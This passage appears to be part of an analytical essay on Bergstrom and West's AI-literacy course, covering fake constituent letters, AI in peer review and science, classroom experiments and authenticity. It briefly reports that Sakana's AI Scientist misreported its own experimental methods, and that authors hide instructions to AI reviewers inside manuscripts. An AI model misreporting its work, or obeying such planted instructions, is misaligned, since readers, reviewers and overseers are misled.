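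That result concerns current products, and later ones may be better. The bigger gap in the argument is that a chatbot can adapt the style of an answer without changing its facts. It can explain inflation to a farmer using grain prices and to a teacher using salaries, and give both the same rate. Shared understanding breaks down only if the facts differ. Bergstrom and West think they will, because users dislike being contradicted and companies want to keep them engaged.

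The fear is that millions of people will get different falsehoods, whereas the lesson from Grok is that a single owner can give them all the same one. A company could do both, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If many people ask the same few models the same question, chatbots could even make their ideas of the world more alike than cable news and social media did.

### Between voters and representatives

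In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Bergstrom and West write in the eighteenth lesson that most were fakes sent by bots, and that these were fairly easy to detect because many of the messages appeared thousands of times. A language model can write a different message for every invented citizen, and other programs can supply a photograph or a voice for phone calls.

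They call this a "man-in-the-middle attack on democracy", after the practice of secretly intercepting messages between two parties. Jamming would be a closer comparison, because the real letters still arrive. Suppose that 1,000 people write to their representative about a bill, 700 of them against it. If a lobbyist adds 4,000 unique fake letters in favor, the share against falls from 70 percent to 14. A representative who believes the letters is misled, and one who suspects fraud may ignore them all, including those from the 700 real opponents.

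On 6 July 2026 Bergstrom and West added that the United States is particularly exposed. Its members of Congress represent more people than legislators in any other democracy except India, averaging about 760,000 for each House member. A politician in a small district may know many of the people who write, but a member of Congress has to rely on letters, calls and forms that a machine can imitate. This explains how an attack could succeed, but Bergstrom and West don't measure how often officials now receive machine-written letters or whether those letters change any decisions.

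One defense is to check that writers are real, but Bergstrom and West point out that this threatens anonymity. They mention dissidents in Saudi Arabia and queer teenagers in Tennessee, who can tell their stories online only if nobody can identify them. Most people who write to a member of Congress, however, can safely give a name and address, which the office needs to check whether they live in the district. A public forum that required the same would shut out the people who most need anonymity.

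## Language models in science and peer review

Bergstrom and West both study how researchers publish and compete. They fear that machine-written text will mislead readers in politics, but in science they object to it even when it is accurate, because they think scientists lose something when they don't do their own writing.

### Writing and reviewing as thinking

Bergstrom and West wrote with the linguist Emily Bender in *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), a debate among four groups of scientists. They argue that one more paper may not be progress for science in the way that one more car a day is progress for a car factory, because the goal of science is to understand the world. Papers are messages that scientists send one another as they work towards that goal. Writing also helps scientists form and refine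 their ideas, so those who leave the drafting to a program give up some of the thinking too.

Bergstrom argues that a peer reviewer owes colleagues a close evaluation of their methods and reasoning, and that a reviewer who has a model write the report gives up that duty. In 2025 Dritjon Gruda, who studies organizational behavior, recommended using a model to rephrase a reviewer's own notes, as long as it did not write the whole review. Bergstrom replied that superficial notes and a model's synthesis of them fall "far, far short" of an adequate review (quoted in Mind Matters, 2025). The two may disagree less than it seems, since Bergstrom's complaint depends on the notes being superficial.

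Bergstrom and Joe Bak-Coleman developed the argument in a 2025 essay for *Nature*, and the course quotes its central passage. They write that when scientists hand a task to an AI tool, it is "a tacit admission that the work is not worth doing by the scientist". They don't mind if the task is formatting a bibliography, but they expect scientists under time pressure to hand over more and more, and to lose chances to think about science, discuss it and come up with ideas.

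This argument depends on a judgment about what science is for and a factual claim about how scientists come to understand things. Many enthusiasts accept the judgment. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman expected AI to help science greatly, but wanted people to choose the problems and understand the answers. But Eric Schulz and his colleagues would let a program choose research topics if it had proved good at choosing them. The judgment also suits some sciences better than others, because a patient wants a drug that works even if nobody knows why.

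It is plausible that scientists learn from writing and reviewing, but Bergstrom and his co-authors don't measure how much. Scientists can't learn equally from every review. One may learn a lot from the first careful review in a month and little from the tenth. In a mathematical model of peer review, Bergstrom and Gross (2025, *Will anyone review this paper?*) assume that reviewing a manuscript burdens the reviewer more than it benefits them.

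Another group in the debate, led by Marco Marelli, argued without presenting data that writing aids could reduce the disadvantage of researchers who are not native English speakers. Bergstrom and West can mostly agree, because they accept proofreading by language models and, with Bender, have allowed that the models may be adequate for translation. A scientist who drafts an article in Korean and has a model translate it has still done the thinking that drafting requires.

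### Papers for fifteen dollars

Bergstrom and West, in *The AI Scientist*, the twelfth lesson of their course, compare two uses of AI. Their colleague David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and his group built a system that predicts the structures of proteins. The group also had a model dream up proteins with functions that natural ones lack, then made the proteins in the laboratory to see whether the model was right. (Bergstrom and West describe this as taking advantage of the model's tendency to "hallucinate", the word they reject for chatbots.)

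Bergstrom and West's bad example is a system from the company Sakana AI, which announced in 2024 that it could do a whole research project, from the idea through experiments and manuscript to peer review. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist* put the cost at approximately $15 per paper. Bergstrom and West call this "merely hype" and point out that the system misreported the methods of its own experiments. They would object even if the system worked, because the value of research lies in what people come to understand, and scientists already struggle to find the good papers among too many.

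They also write in the lesson that language models don't reason, synthesize evidence or draw on previous literature, but their objection to Sakana doesn't depend on this claim.

In their guide for instructors, Bergstrom and West suggest comparing Sakana's announcement with Taylorism, the early twentieth-century management method that aimed to get the most output from each worker. They also ask students what it would mean to "democratize" science. AI companies say their research tools do this, but Bergstrom and West suspect that some could instead concentrate research in a few large companies that can afford the computing. The assigned reading is a paper by Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett about illusions of understanding, in which scientists who rely on AI believe they understand more than they do. Better models would not remove this danger, because it doesn't depend on the tools making mistakes.

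Sakana's system has since done better than "merely hype" implies. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, with the organizers' agreement. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, one paper scored 6.33, above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as planned. The other two fell short, and none came close to the standard of the main conference. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their March *Nature* article on the system that a workshop has a "substantially lower" bar.

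Passing peer review once is also weak evidence of quality. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Two questions that people had already answered

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI research without relying on ordinary peer review. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so an AI agent could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude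 Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, separate computing credits and full web access. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the graders. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question on this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

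The agents lacked judgment. They started with promising ideas much like the original authors', tested them on small datasets, some made up by hand, and gave up when the tests failed. The agent working on personas planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The agents ran a reviewing program on their own drafts, and when it rejected the drafts in all fifteen rounds, they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

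These failures only partly fit the description of a bullshit machine. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went the other way. However, one grader found the prose so "dense and heavily hedged" that it obscured what the agent had done. The other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed. G. A. Cohen would count obscure writing and bad inference as bullshit, but neither is indifference to the truth.

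The study covers only two questions, and the graders, who had their own answers in mind, knew that a machine had written the papers. A second run on one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. Language models have made faster progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but no program can reliably check whether an agent's experiment was a good way to answer the question.

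The budgets are also relevant to Bergstrom and West's doubts about democratizing science. The agents used between a third and two-fifths of their $3,000, so each rejected paper cost more than $1,000, excluding the computing for experiments. That is about 70 times Sakana's price, but still very little compared with several months of a researcher's salary. If such systems start to work, cost alone is unlikely to keep small laboratories from using them, though the laboratories would depend on the few companies that own the models.

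### What has reached the journals

Bergstrom and West searched the publisher Elsevier's database for signs of chatbot use. In one paper on surgical care for infants, a sentence breaks off into a chatbot's apology that, as an AI language model, it has no access to patient data. Evidently no author, reviewer or editor had read that sentence. The journal later retracted the paper because the authors had not obtained patients' consent.

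Researchers can measure such carelessness by counting invented references, because anyone can check whether a cited article exists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large searches for them. In a study published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers containing at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate.

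Zhao and colleagues, who also searched about 2.5 million papers, estimated that nearly 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025. Part of the difference probably arises because their report, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), includes preprints that had not been peer reviewed. Estimates also depend on the standard of proof. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) searched papers on computing education and found 464 suspicious references, but confirmed only 30 as invented after checking by hand.

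Experts on language models also publish papers with invented references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 such papers at three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

Even at the early 2026 rate, more than 99 percent of biomedical papers had no detected invented references. But invented references are unusually easy to catch, and these counts would not include careless summaries of real articles. In 2023 Bender, Bergstrom and West worried about people flooding journals with fake papers. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers with only a few invented references, spread widely across the literature. That looks more like ordinary researchers using chatbots without checking, which is closer to what Bergstrom and Bak-Coleman described.

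At ICLR 2026, reviewers seem to have relied on AI more than authors did. The company Pangram ran its detection software on the conference's submissions and reviews. It found that 61 percent of the papers were mostly human-written and that more than half the text was AI-generated in 9 percent, as quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026). The software classed 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). More than half showed some AI involvement.

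*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that Pangram's estimate has not been peer reviewed. Machine learning researchers are also more likely than most scientists to use these tools. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) points out that sorting reviews into human and machine work oversimplifies, because many reviewers make the judgments themselves and use a model to polish the wording. In a survey cited by *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 53 percent of reviewers said they used AI in some way.

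### Whether AI makes reviews better

The best evidence that language models can help reviewers comes from a randomized study of 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. A language model gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, which became clearer and easier for authors to act on. *Peer review in the age of machines* describes what appears to be the same study and reports no measurable improvement in acceptance decisions or in the quality of the revised papers.

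Some studies have compared AI reviews with human ones. *Peer review in the age of AI* mentions a fairly small study by the medical journal *BMJ*, in which language models' reports matched or exceeded those of human reviewers on a few measures. In 2023 Schulz and colleagues cited a survey in which 82.4 percent of users found GPT-4's feedback more beneficial than that of at least some human reviewers. That is a low standard, because most scientists have received at least one bad review.

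Other evidence is less favorable. An analysis of 11,000 machine-written reviews found that the models' ratings were more positive than people's, varied less and were overconfident. Another study found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the AI reviews included many of the flaws that the human graders noticed, but listed them among minor complaints without showing which mattered most. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who works on these tools, similarly finds AI excellent at spotting gaps but thinks people still have to make the judgment calls.

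The ICLR study doesn't conflict with Bergstrom's position, because the reviewers had read the papers and written their reports before the model commented. His objection applies to reviews written entirely by a model. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026) reports that authors have begun to exploit such reviews by hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which works only if the reviewer gives the manuscript to a model.

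### If the tools made no mistakes

Bergstrom's latest argument accepts nearly all of the enthusiasts' claims for language models. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), including Bergstrom and Crockett, assume that the models save time, cost almost nothing and add no errors. They then ask how scientists would use the time saved.

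In their model, a project starts with a discovery phase of length *s*, after which the researcher learns its value *v*. She can drop it or develop it. Development includes required work of length *a*, such as making figures and submitting the manuscript, and then as much optional improvement as she likes, with diminishing returns. If *t* is the total time spent on development, *u(t)* is the share of the project's value that she obtains. Her long-run rate of return is

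*λ = average value obtained per project ÷ (s + average development time)*

A researcher does best to keep improving each paper until another day on it would add no more than λ, the amount she could gain per day by moving on. Anything that makes her faster raises λ, which gives her more reason to stop early.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the parts interact. The assumptions are that discovery takes three months, required work takes one month, each month of optional work captures 63 percent of the value still missing, and project values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the researcher's best strategy, with papers and total value relative to 100 without AI.

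| What AI speeds up twofold | Projects published | Share of its value that a middling project reaches | Papers per year | Total value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 84% | 100 | 100 |
| Discovery | 65% | 78% | 138 | 143 |
| Required work | 80% | 83% | 114 | 108 |
| Optional improvement | 79% | 91% | 116 | 119 |
| All three | 75% | 84% | 200 | 200 |

Duede and colleagues conclude that language models push scientists "to do more, less well". In their model, a researcher becomes choosier about projects when AI speeds up discovery and less choosy when it speeds up required work, but she develops each paper less thoroughly in both cases. Papers become more thorough, however, if AI speeds up the optional work of improving them. And if AI halves the time every stage takes, the researcher does twice as many projects exactly as well as before, because this is like changing the unit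 of time.

Total value also rises in every row. If the value to the researcher matches the value to science, that gain justifies the less thorough papers. The model is a reason for concern only if the extra papers burden other people, most likely reviewers and readers.

Bergstrom and Gross earlier modeled how a rise in submissions can weaken peer review, in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (PLoS Biology, February 2026). Authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are, and submit to a top journal only if the chance of acceptance justifies the trouble. If publication there is worth five times the trouble of submitting, an author will submit whenever the chance is at least one in five. When submissions increase, there aren't enough good reviewers, so editors turn to less suitable ones or ask the good ones to do more, and decisions become less accurate.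 Weaker papers then have a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit them.

Faster writing adds manuscripts to this cycle, but the model also supports an argument for AI reviewers that Bergstrom and Gross don't pursue. If a machine could judge papers accurately, it would relieve the shortage of reviewers and discourage authors from submitting weak papers in the hope of getting lucky. A journal with limited space could correct for generous scores by raising its threshold, but that wouldn't help if the scores failed to separate good papers from bad ones. The studies so far don't establish that language models can reliably tell the two apart.

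Duede and colleagues also disclose how they used AI. They wrote the text without it, apart from spelling and grammar checks. Bergstrom used ChatGPT to adjust figure labels and help with formatting, and he and Gross had ChatGPT and Gemini suggest strategies for the proofs, which the team then wrote. Duede had Claude check the proofs, and Crockett used no language models. In the *Nature* essay, Bergstrom limited AI use to formatting bibliographies, and looking for proof strategies is much closer to the thinking he wanted scientists to keep doing themselves. But he and his co-authors could check every suggestion, and they say exactly what the models did.

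## What the course teaches about writing and learning

Bergstrom and West ask both students and scientists to do their own writing when writing is how they come to understand something. They make the case in three lessons of their 2025 course, on writing, education and authenticity.

### A why-not-to course

Bergstrom announced the course as the one "that we think every college freshman needs to take". He and West had spent eight months on it, after talking to hundreds of educators, employers, researchers and policymakers. Each of its 18 short lessons ends with a principle and a discussion question. Bergstrom and West call it a humanities course because its subject is how to live among language models, and neither teachers nor students need a technical background. In their guide for instructors, they write that it teaches when and why to use generative AI and, "perhaps most importantly",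 why not to. A teacher can spend an hour on any one lesson, or cover them all in two weeks by assigning four or five before each class.

Bergstrom and Jevin West want students to debate the question in the course's title, "Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?", so the teacher begins by asking the class which description is closer to the truth. Students already use chatbots every day, and many feel uneasy about it because teachers have scolded them. Bergstrom wrote at the launch that lecturing them about right and wrong works less well than letting them explore. The guide therefore supplies material for both sides. It links to one article for and one against the claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT is a "calculator for words". It also recommends John Warner's *More Than Words*, which opposes handing writing over to machines, and then has the teacher ask whether Warner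 is just defending a dying art, like the scribes who protested against the printing press.

The course does not treat the two sides quite evenly, though. Every lesson ends with Bergstrom and West's own verdict, such as the instruction not to use a language model for a love note or a condolence letter. The guide suggests what to ask a class that unanimously hates one Google advertisement, but has no suggestions for a class that likes it. Bergstrom calls their viewpoint "cautious, but not deflationary", and a student who argues that the models are oracles will be disagreeing with the reading.

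In an exercise for the third lesson, a teacher can stage a Turing test. A teaching assistant waits outside the room, connected by a chat program, and the class decides what to write. In one conversation, the assistant pastes the class's messages into ChatGPT, which has been told to play a teenager, and pastes back its replies. In the other, the assistant answers in person but types in a separate window first, so that the program's "user is typing" notice doesn't reveal that a person is writing. After five minutes of each, the class votes on which was ChatGPT. A class that guesses will be right half the time, so a single vote is weak evidence about whether machines can pass. The discussion afterwards is more useful, because students have to say which clues they relied on.

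### Writing to find out what one thinks

In the tenth lesson, *The Human Art of Writing*, Bergstrom and West respond to students who ask them why they may use calculators but not ChatGPT. They reply that arithmetic is mechanical and has a single right answer, whereas there are many ways to say something. People also write partly to find out what they think, so someone who has a machine do the writing loses that chance to think.

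How often a tool gives the right answer matters less here than Bergstrom and West suggest. A calculator's answers are right, but a child who uses one before learning to multiply misses the practice, which is why schools continue to teach multiplication. An engineer who learned it long ago loses almost nothing. Likewise, the harm in machine writing depends on whether the person still has thinking to do, so it is greater for a student working out why the First World War began than for a clerk confirming a delivery date.

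Bergstrom and West also argue that language models write badly, producing rambling prose that lacks rhythm, recycles worn metaphors and drifts toward the average of the training text. They say that training a model only on great writers would not help, because the median of several good styles isn't necessarily good, and great writing, such as the opening sentence of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, is unpredictable. This is the part of the lesson that better models could most easily make outdated, and the *Changelog* lists no revision of it since the launch. The argument about thinking is less vulnerable, since a student who submits a machine-written essay misses the same practice however good the essay is.

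Oxford University defines plagiarism as presenting work or ideas from another source as one's own without full acknowledgement, and explicitly includes AI-generated text. Bergstrom and West accept using a model to proofread, because asking a friend to check one's spelling isn't plagiarism either. They show ChatGPT catching a misspelling and a repeated word in a paragraph of the lesson itself. But they warn against having a model rewrite a passage, summarize a set of articles or turn an outline into an essay, because the writer can't tell whether it has copied a long string of words from its training text. For the same reason, they object to Writefull, a program that writes abstracts for scientific papers, where any copied text would be in the part most people read.

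The risk of copying is a weak reason to forbid all this, because a writer can search for a suspicious sentence, and the objection would not apply to a model that never copied. The argument about thinking better explains the case of the outline, because students often discover that two points contradict each other only when they try to write the sentence that joins them.

### Struggle and tutors

In *Transforming Education?*, the eleventh lesson, Bergstrom and West say that writing an essay teaches students to do research, read primary texts, organize an argument and develop a voice. They quote Ted Chiang, who compares using ChatGPT for assignments to bringing a forklift into the weight room. In October 2025 they added a comic by the artist Nick Sousanis that shows a straight line from A to B above a line that wanders all over the page. Sousanis calls the wandering line, with its mistakes,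 struggles and surprises, learning. In a version on his own site, he warns that a machine that does the work "conflates answers with learning".

Bergstrom and West make the same case for reading, since readers think and connect ideas as they go, and a summary removes both that opportunity and the author's voice. They understand that students take the shortcut because they feel short of time and believe they can't compete with classmates who use AI. They conclude that "writing outside of the classroom is dying" and admit that instructors, themselves included, are flailing for a response.

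Bergstrom and West don't want schools to ban AI. They approve of chatbots as partners for practicing a foreign language, because factual errors matter little to someone learning grammar. They also accept tutoring programs that answer motivated students' questions, and coding assistants for people who already have a foundation in programming. They are less keen on using chatbots to brainstorm, because psychologists have found that people who see one possible solution to a problem tend to be less creative at solving it.

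Bergstrom and his co-author, Jevin West, doubt that AI tutors will transform schools, as Sal Khan of the Khan Academy predicts. They recall that massive open online courses were supposed to replace the lecture hall by 2025 but did not, because people are motivated by other people. They write that there is "little evidence about the educational value of AI tutors", and accuse school districts of rushing to adopt them on the advice of vendors. One of their examples is a classroom chatbot that plays Anne Frank in a bland American accent and talks like a therapist.

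### Experiments with students

Bergstrom and West cite no experiments for the claim that chatbots take the learning out of schoolwork. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested it with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. During mathematics practice, some students used an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, some used a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems, and those with the hinting version scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practiced without AI, and students who had used the hinting version did about the same as those who had practiced without AI.

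In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a similar test with 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant were not faster by a statistically significant margin, and they scored lower on a quiz about the library. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The participants were working programmers rather than students, but they had the foundation in coding that the lesson uses as an example, and they still learned less with the assistant.

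Other experiments found learning gains. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving, with the topics swapped for half the students. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), Martín De Simone and colleagues evaluated a six-week after-school program in Nigeria in which secondary students practiced English with a chatbot under teachers' guidance.

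| Experiment | What the AI did | Result on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Answered whatever students asked | 17% lower than students with no AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, hinting chatbot | Gave hints toward a solution | About the same as students with no AI |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote or explained code | 50% on the quiz, against 67% without AI |
| Kestin and colleagues | Taught a lesson step by step | 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations above the class |
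| De Simone and colleagues | Held practice conversations | 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students outside the program |

A gain of 0.23 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile, and a gain of 0.73 to about the 77th. The Harvard figure is very large, and there are reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere. The students were highly selected, the experiment covered only two topics, and the tests came straight after the lessons. The instructors had also written worked solutions into the tutor's instructions, which few teachers have time to do. In Nigeria, the comparison group had no extra classes, so some of the gain may come from the additional hours and the teachers.

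The Turkish experiment is the most informative because its two chatbots ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions and the material those instructions contained. The forklift comparison fits the ordinary chatbot, which students used to do the work for them, but not a program that makes students do the work themselves. Bergstrom and West are right about the product most students have on their phones, but their remark about "little evidence" is out of date. The only change the *Changelog* records in this lesson is the comic.

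Their point about motivation is harder to settle. Kestin and colleagues' students said they felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor than in class, the opposite of what Bergstrom and West predict. But those students were describing single lessons, and the online courses Bergstrom and West have in mind lost people over weeks and months.

A small, well-known experiment at the MIT Media Lab tested the claim about essays directly. StarTalk's *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna* describes how students wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google or unaided while researchers recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the least functional connectivity, a measure of how far activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. That is weak evidence about learning, since letting a machine write takes less effort than writing. Kosmyna's 2025 preprint reports stronger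 evidence. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. People who can't recall what their essay said have probably not used it to work out what they think.

### Fan letters and apologies

The argument about learning doesn't apply to a letter that nobody assigned as an exercise. In *Authenticity*, the fourteenth lesson, Bergstrom and West object to machine-written letters because they think people want letters to be authentic. They compare this to the way people attend sporting events in person although television gives them a much better view, and to readers' fury when parts of James Frey's memoir *A Million Little Pieces* turned out to be invented. In Google's "Dear Sydney" advertisement, shown during the 2024 Olympics, a father has Gemini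 write his daughter's fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone because it has to be "just right". Bergstrom and West reply that an Olympian wants a child's enthusiasm, not perfect grammar. They add that expressing feelings one didn't have is bullshit. That is true, but it doesn't apply here, because the girl really does admire the hurdler, even though the words aren't hers.

Bergstrom and West base their account of apology on the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts. In this theory, some utterances perform an act, such as promising, naming a ship or apologizing, and they succeed only under certain conditions. A child on a playground who taps another with a stick and dubs him a knight has not made him one. An apology needs a speaker who feels remorse and is the kind of agent that can apologize. Bergstrom and West argue that a language model meets neither condition, because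 it has no remorse and no will to do better. They also note that chatbots often apologize for a mistake, promise to stop and then repeat it.

Austin distinguished between these two conditions. A ceremony fails if the wrong person performs it, whereas an insincere performance by the right person is hollow but still counts. Someone who makes a promise with no intention of keeping it, for example, has still promised. If a chatbot isn't an agent, its "I'm sorry" fails in the same way as the knighthood.

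A person who sends an apology drafted by a chatbot is capable of apologizing and may be truly sorry. In their guide, Bergstrom and West say this is still worse than buying a printed sympathy card, because the sender passes off the machine's words as his own. By that reasoning, a sender who admits to using a chatbot should be no worse than one who sends a card. But in February 2023, staff at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about a mass shooting at Michigan State University, and the students were outraged even though a line at the end credited ChatGPT. Bergstrom and West mention the email but not the credit. A more likely explanation than deception is that people judge how much someone cares by the effort they put in, and a chatbot lets anyone send a long, tender message without effort.

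On 24 August 2026 Bergstrom and West rewrote the lesson's explanation of why such writing is inauthentic. They had said that a model "cannot communicate on our behalf" because it doesn't know what we think, but also that using one might be fine for corporate memos. They now call a model that writes for someone a "communication surrogate". They say that using one can be reasonable for conveying facts in a neutral tone, as in a memo on accounting procedures, but that people who use one to express thoughts or feelings lose the authenticity that comes from doing it personally. This removes the contradiction and places the fault in the user's choice rather than in the machine. Bergstrom and West still say that a model can't express our feelings because it doesn't know them, which is a poor reason, since a user can type them in. Even if a father told Gemini exactly what his daughter loves about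 the hurdler, the letter would be inauthentic because she didn't write it.

The classroom exercise for this lesson applies the distinction. Students write tasks that somebody could give a language model, including bad ideas, on separate sticky notes. The teacher draws three boxes on the whiteboard, one for tasks where nobody should use a model, one for tasks where authenticity doesn't matter, and one for tasks where a model can help with the form but the person must supply the content. Students discuss each note and put it in a box. Bergstrom and West would put the fan letter in the first box, an appeal against a parking ticket in the second, and an email asking a professor about an internship in the third. Many students don't know how to address a professor or what such an email looks like. A chatbot can show them, but they have to explain for themselves why they want the internship.

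The third box in the fourteenth lesson is the most valuable, because Bergstrom and West recognize there that students who grew up around professionals already know the etiquette. But it fits poorly with the tenth lesson, where they call it dangerous to have a model reword one's ideas. A student who asks for a template and fills it in follows both lessons, while one who writes a clumsy draft and asks for a polished version follows only the fourteenth.

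Opinions about using AI for personal notes may also vary with age. Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect that he had trouble seeing AI-generated personal messages as sincere, and hoped that using AI to apologize to a friend would remain a faux pas. But he wondered whether his reaction was just middle-aged culture shock.

### How readers and teachers received it

Bergstrom posted the course in February 2025 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew 651 comments. Many commenters were enthusiastic. A bioinformatician who was designing a course on AI for medical students called it a great resource, and another reader praised the lesson on AI in science for separating useful applications from harmful and pointless ones. Others thought the course was too hostile. Several disputed its statement that language models don't reason logically, which was withdrawn four days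 after the thread's date. One reader wanted to recommend the course at work but feared that the title would make him look negative, and suggested keeping only the subtitle, "How to thrive in a ChatGPT world".

An OpenAI employee, who stressed that the opinion was personal, called the course "fairly hazardous to students". The employee wanted students to learn how fast the models were improving, and thought the comparison with autocomplete was overstated because developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The second objection was sound, and in April 2026 Bergstrom and West added an explanation of that training to their first lesson. Progress since then has also supported the first. But students deciding whether to trust an answer need to know how reliable the chatbot is now, and as another commenter replied, the advice does little for them.

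Skeptics may find the course too accepting of language models. One commenter in the thread said their only really good use is spam, whereas Bergstrom and West marvel at what the models can do and teach students when to use them. The eleventh lesson offers no support to teachers who want to keep chatbots out of the classroom altogether.

Educators elsewhere quickly took up the course. The education writer Stephen Downes (2025) liked its mix of text and interactive elements but remarked that the "course" is really a series of web pages. The Technical University of Denmark (DTU) lists it as a resource for teaching and for reflecting on one's own use of AI. On 6 March 2025, a month after the launch, a tutorial at Edinburgh had students discuss the "Dear Sydney" advertisement and the Vanderbilt email, then sort writing tasks into three categories with nearly the same names as Bergstrom and West's.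 The worksheet, University of Edinburgh's *On Authenticity, Sincerity, and Apologies from an LLM* (2025), doesn't mention the course but also includes the parking ticket and the internship email, so the course was probably its model.

Teachers may use the site freely but may not adapt it. When a lecturer asked whether he could copy parts into his own slides, Bergstrom answered that he had deliberately avoided a Creative Commons license because the course was still changing, so reuse with modifications was not allowed for the time being. This keeps outdated copies from circulating, but it is less convenient for teachers who would rather build the material into their own courses.

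Bergstrom has since given talks about the course. The abstracts for his 2026 lectures in Copenhagen and at the University of Idaho (13 April) now recommend it to high school students as well as college freshmen. In both, he promises to discuss what he and West have learned about teaching undergraduates to think about being learners and scholars in a world with ChatGPT, but he doesn't say what those lessons are.

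The guide for instructors and the *Changelog* also don't report any test of whether the course works. A good test would have to measure judgment, not just distrust. Suppose a teacher gives students twenty chatbot answers, ten of them wrong. A student who rejects all twenty catches every error without learning when to use a chatbot, so the score must also count the correct answers that students reject. Asking students whether the course helped them would not be enough, because people judge their own learning badly. In the Turkish experiment, the students set back by the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned any less.

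## What Bergstrom and West say about AI risk

Bergstrom and West's remarks on the dangers of AI come from an essay, a public conversation and a few short passages in the 2025 course, all from 2023 to 2025. Nearly all of them concern how machine-made text affects people's understanding of the world. The heads of the companies they criticize now publicly discuss whether AI could escape human control or kill people in large numbers, but Bergstrom and West say little about this in their published work, and none of the course's 18 lessons is about it.

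### Their remarks since 2023

Bergstrom and Ogbunu came closest to commenting on doomsday warnings in their Undark essay of 6 April 2023. At the end, they write that they want better words for AI's mistakes so that people can think more clearly about dealing with algorithms, and that they don't want to encourage "fear-mongering over a pending 'war against the machines'". They also warn that if people wait too long, the flaws "may become too big to fix".

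The month before, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited "profound risks to society and humanity", as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) puts the number of signatures at over 30,000. Bergstrom and Ogbunu don't mention the letter. They may have had it in mind, or they may have been thinking of films like *The Terminator*. Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of others released a one-sentence statement ranking "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war, but that was almost eight weeks after Bergstrom and Ogbunu wrote, so they can't have meant it.

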